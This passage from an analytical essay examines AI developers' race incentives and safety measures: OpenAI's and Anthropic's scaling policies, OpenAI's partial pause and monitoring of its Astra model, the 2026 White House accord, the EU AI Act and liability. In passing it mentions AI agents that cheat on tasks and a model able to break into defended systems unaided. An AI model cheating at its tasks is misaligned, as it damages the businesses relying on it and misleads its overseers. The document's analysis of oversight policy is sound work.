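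Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. The conditions prevent OpenAI from matching a careless rival exactly, but they let the rival determine how low the minimum is. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival gets more dangerous. If a rival's model already gives criminals nearly everything they need for an attack, a second model with weak safeguards adds little to the overall risk.

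Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the policy required the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did, and to pause if it couldn't. Semafor reports that the new version dropped the pledge to pause, and that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version from July, gives a fuller argument. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

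- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

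Anthropic loses the least by delaying in these situations. It makes no firm promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Similarly, in the 2013 model with public information, the leader becomes less cautious as its lead shrinks. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If it goes ahead with a risky model mainly because rivals are also creating risk, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision.

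According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company see the new policy as a broken commitment. Anthropic's argument has some merit, since Gan's model also implies that one lab's pause achieves much less than a shared one. But in that model, a lone pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe requires the further assumption that its safety research, or its influence on others, reduces danger by more than its models add.

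OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model could break into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's 2025 framework says that the company should halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

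OpenAI tightened its security controls, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. The pause was partial, since work that met the requirements could continue. But it was voluntary and happened while OpenAI was competing with other developers, so it counts against the view that competition always overrides caution.

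### Government agreements and laws

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

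The companies later agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, for now, its own standard.

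Gan concludes from the race model that the accord won't slow the labs, because each one still gains just as much by speeding up. Audits might lead them to do more safety work, but the labs would then race faster, which would cancel part of the benefit. Even if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the scenario would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4 percent.

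The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. A company that expects to dominate a market worth trillions might accept even a fine that large, but losing access to European customers could matter more to it.

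| Measure | Force | What it constrains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary | Release of dangerous models, and development of the most dangerous ones, until safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | Mainly safeguards, reporting and review, with delays to development in two situations that depend on rivals |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Monitoring, audits and board oversight |
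| EU AI Act | Legally binding | Risk management and reporting, with the power to keep a model off the market |

None of these measures sets a divergence budget, caps the number of samples a system may choose from, or otherwise limits how hard a developer may optimize against a proxy. The company policies come closest, since a developer that halts training also stops optimizing. The accord regulates only process, and the EU can restrict a model after examining the risk but doesn't prescribe how to train it.

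Rules about process can still support restraint. An outside auditor could have noticed some of OpenAI's incidents sooner, and a company that knows it will be audited has more reason to look for problems itself. In the market example above, better audits raise p, the chance that an unsafe developer is caught. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own limits can't do much if the company is free to loosen them.

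### Why restraint might last

The race models may exaggerate how much a developer loses by being careful. A business that uses an AI agent to handle payments or maintain software doesn't want one that cheats, because the business then has to find and repair the damage. In this market, keeping an agent close to behaviour that people have checked is part of making a good product. The low cheating rates of some of the strongest current models are consistent with this.

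The popularity of a model with a low cheating rate doesn't show that customers reward restraint. The low rate might come from better training methods, and people might choose the model for its speed or price. To learn whether restrained systems keep or lose users, researchers would need to track what customers do when a developer tightens or loosens a limit while the rest of the product stays the same.

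Some developers have been willing to drop a limit that seemed to hold back performance, as with the KL penalty on tasks where a program could check the answers. We can't infer from this whether they would still drop a limit if doing so made their products visibly less reliable.

Liability gives companies another reason to be careful, if they have to pay for the harm their systems cause. It works best for harms a company can afford. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, or killed the people who would sue, the company might pay nothing.

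Customers and courts therefore give developers much more incentive to prevent frequent, visible failures than to prevent rare disasters, which customers can't observe in ordinary use and companies can't fully pay for. A developer could respond by making its system very reliable on everyday tasks while optimizing further and further outside the validated region.

Common rules address this problem more directly, because a company that slows down loses no ground if its rivals have to slow down too. In a 2026 open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on tools that could control how fast frontier AI advances. Critics reply that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the administration's approach as light regulation, which suggests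 that the US is not close to adopting a binding limit on speed.

Governments could also reward careful developers instead of punishing careless ones. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is. Punishing fast developers in that situation could slow useful work that turns out to be harmless.

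A common rule would also strengthen the existing promises. Anthropic has said it will match its competitors if all of them can show that their most capable models are safe, and OpenAI's clause about rivals wouldn't apply if no rival released a dangerous model without safeguards. Both promises depend on knowing what other companies are doing, including with unreleased models. Governments and companies that want restraint to last therefore need a way to verify each other's internal progress, but the accord doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results.
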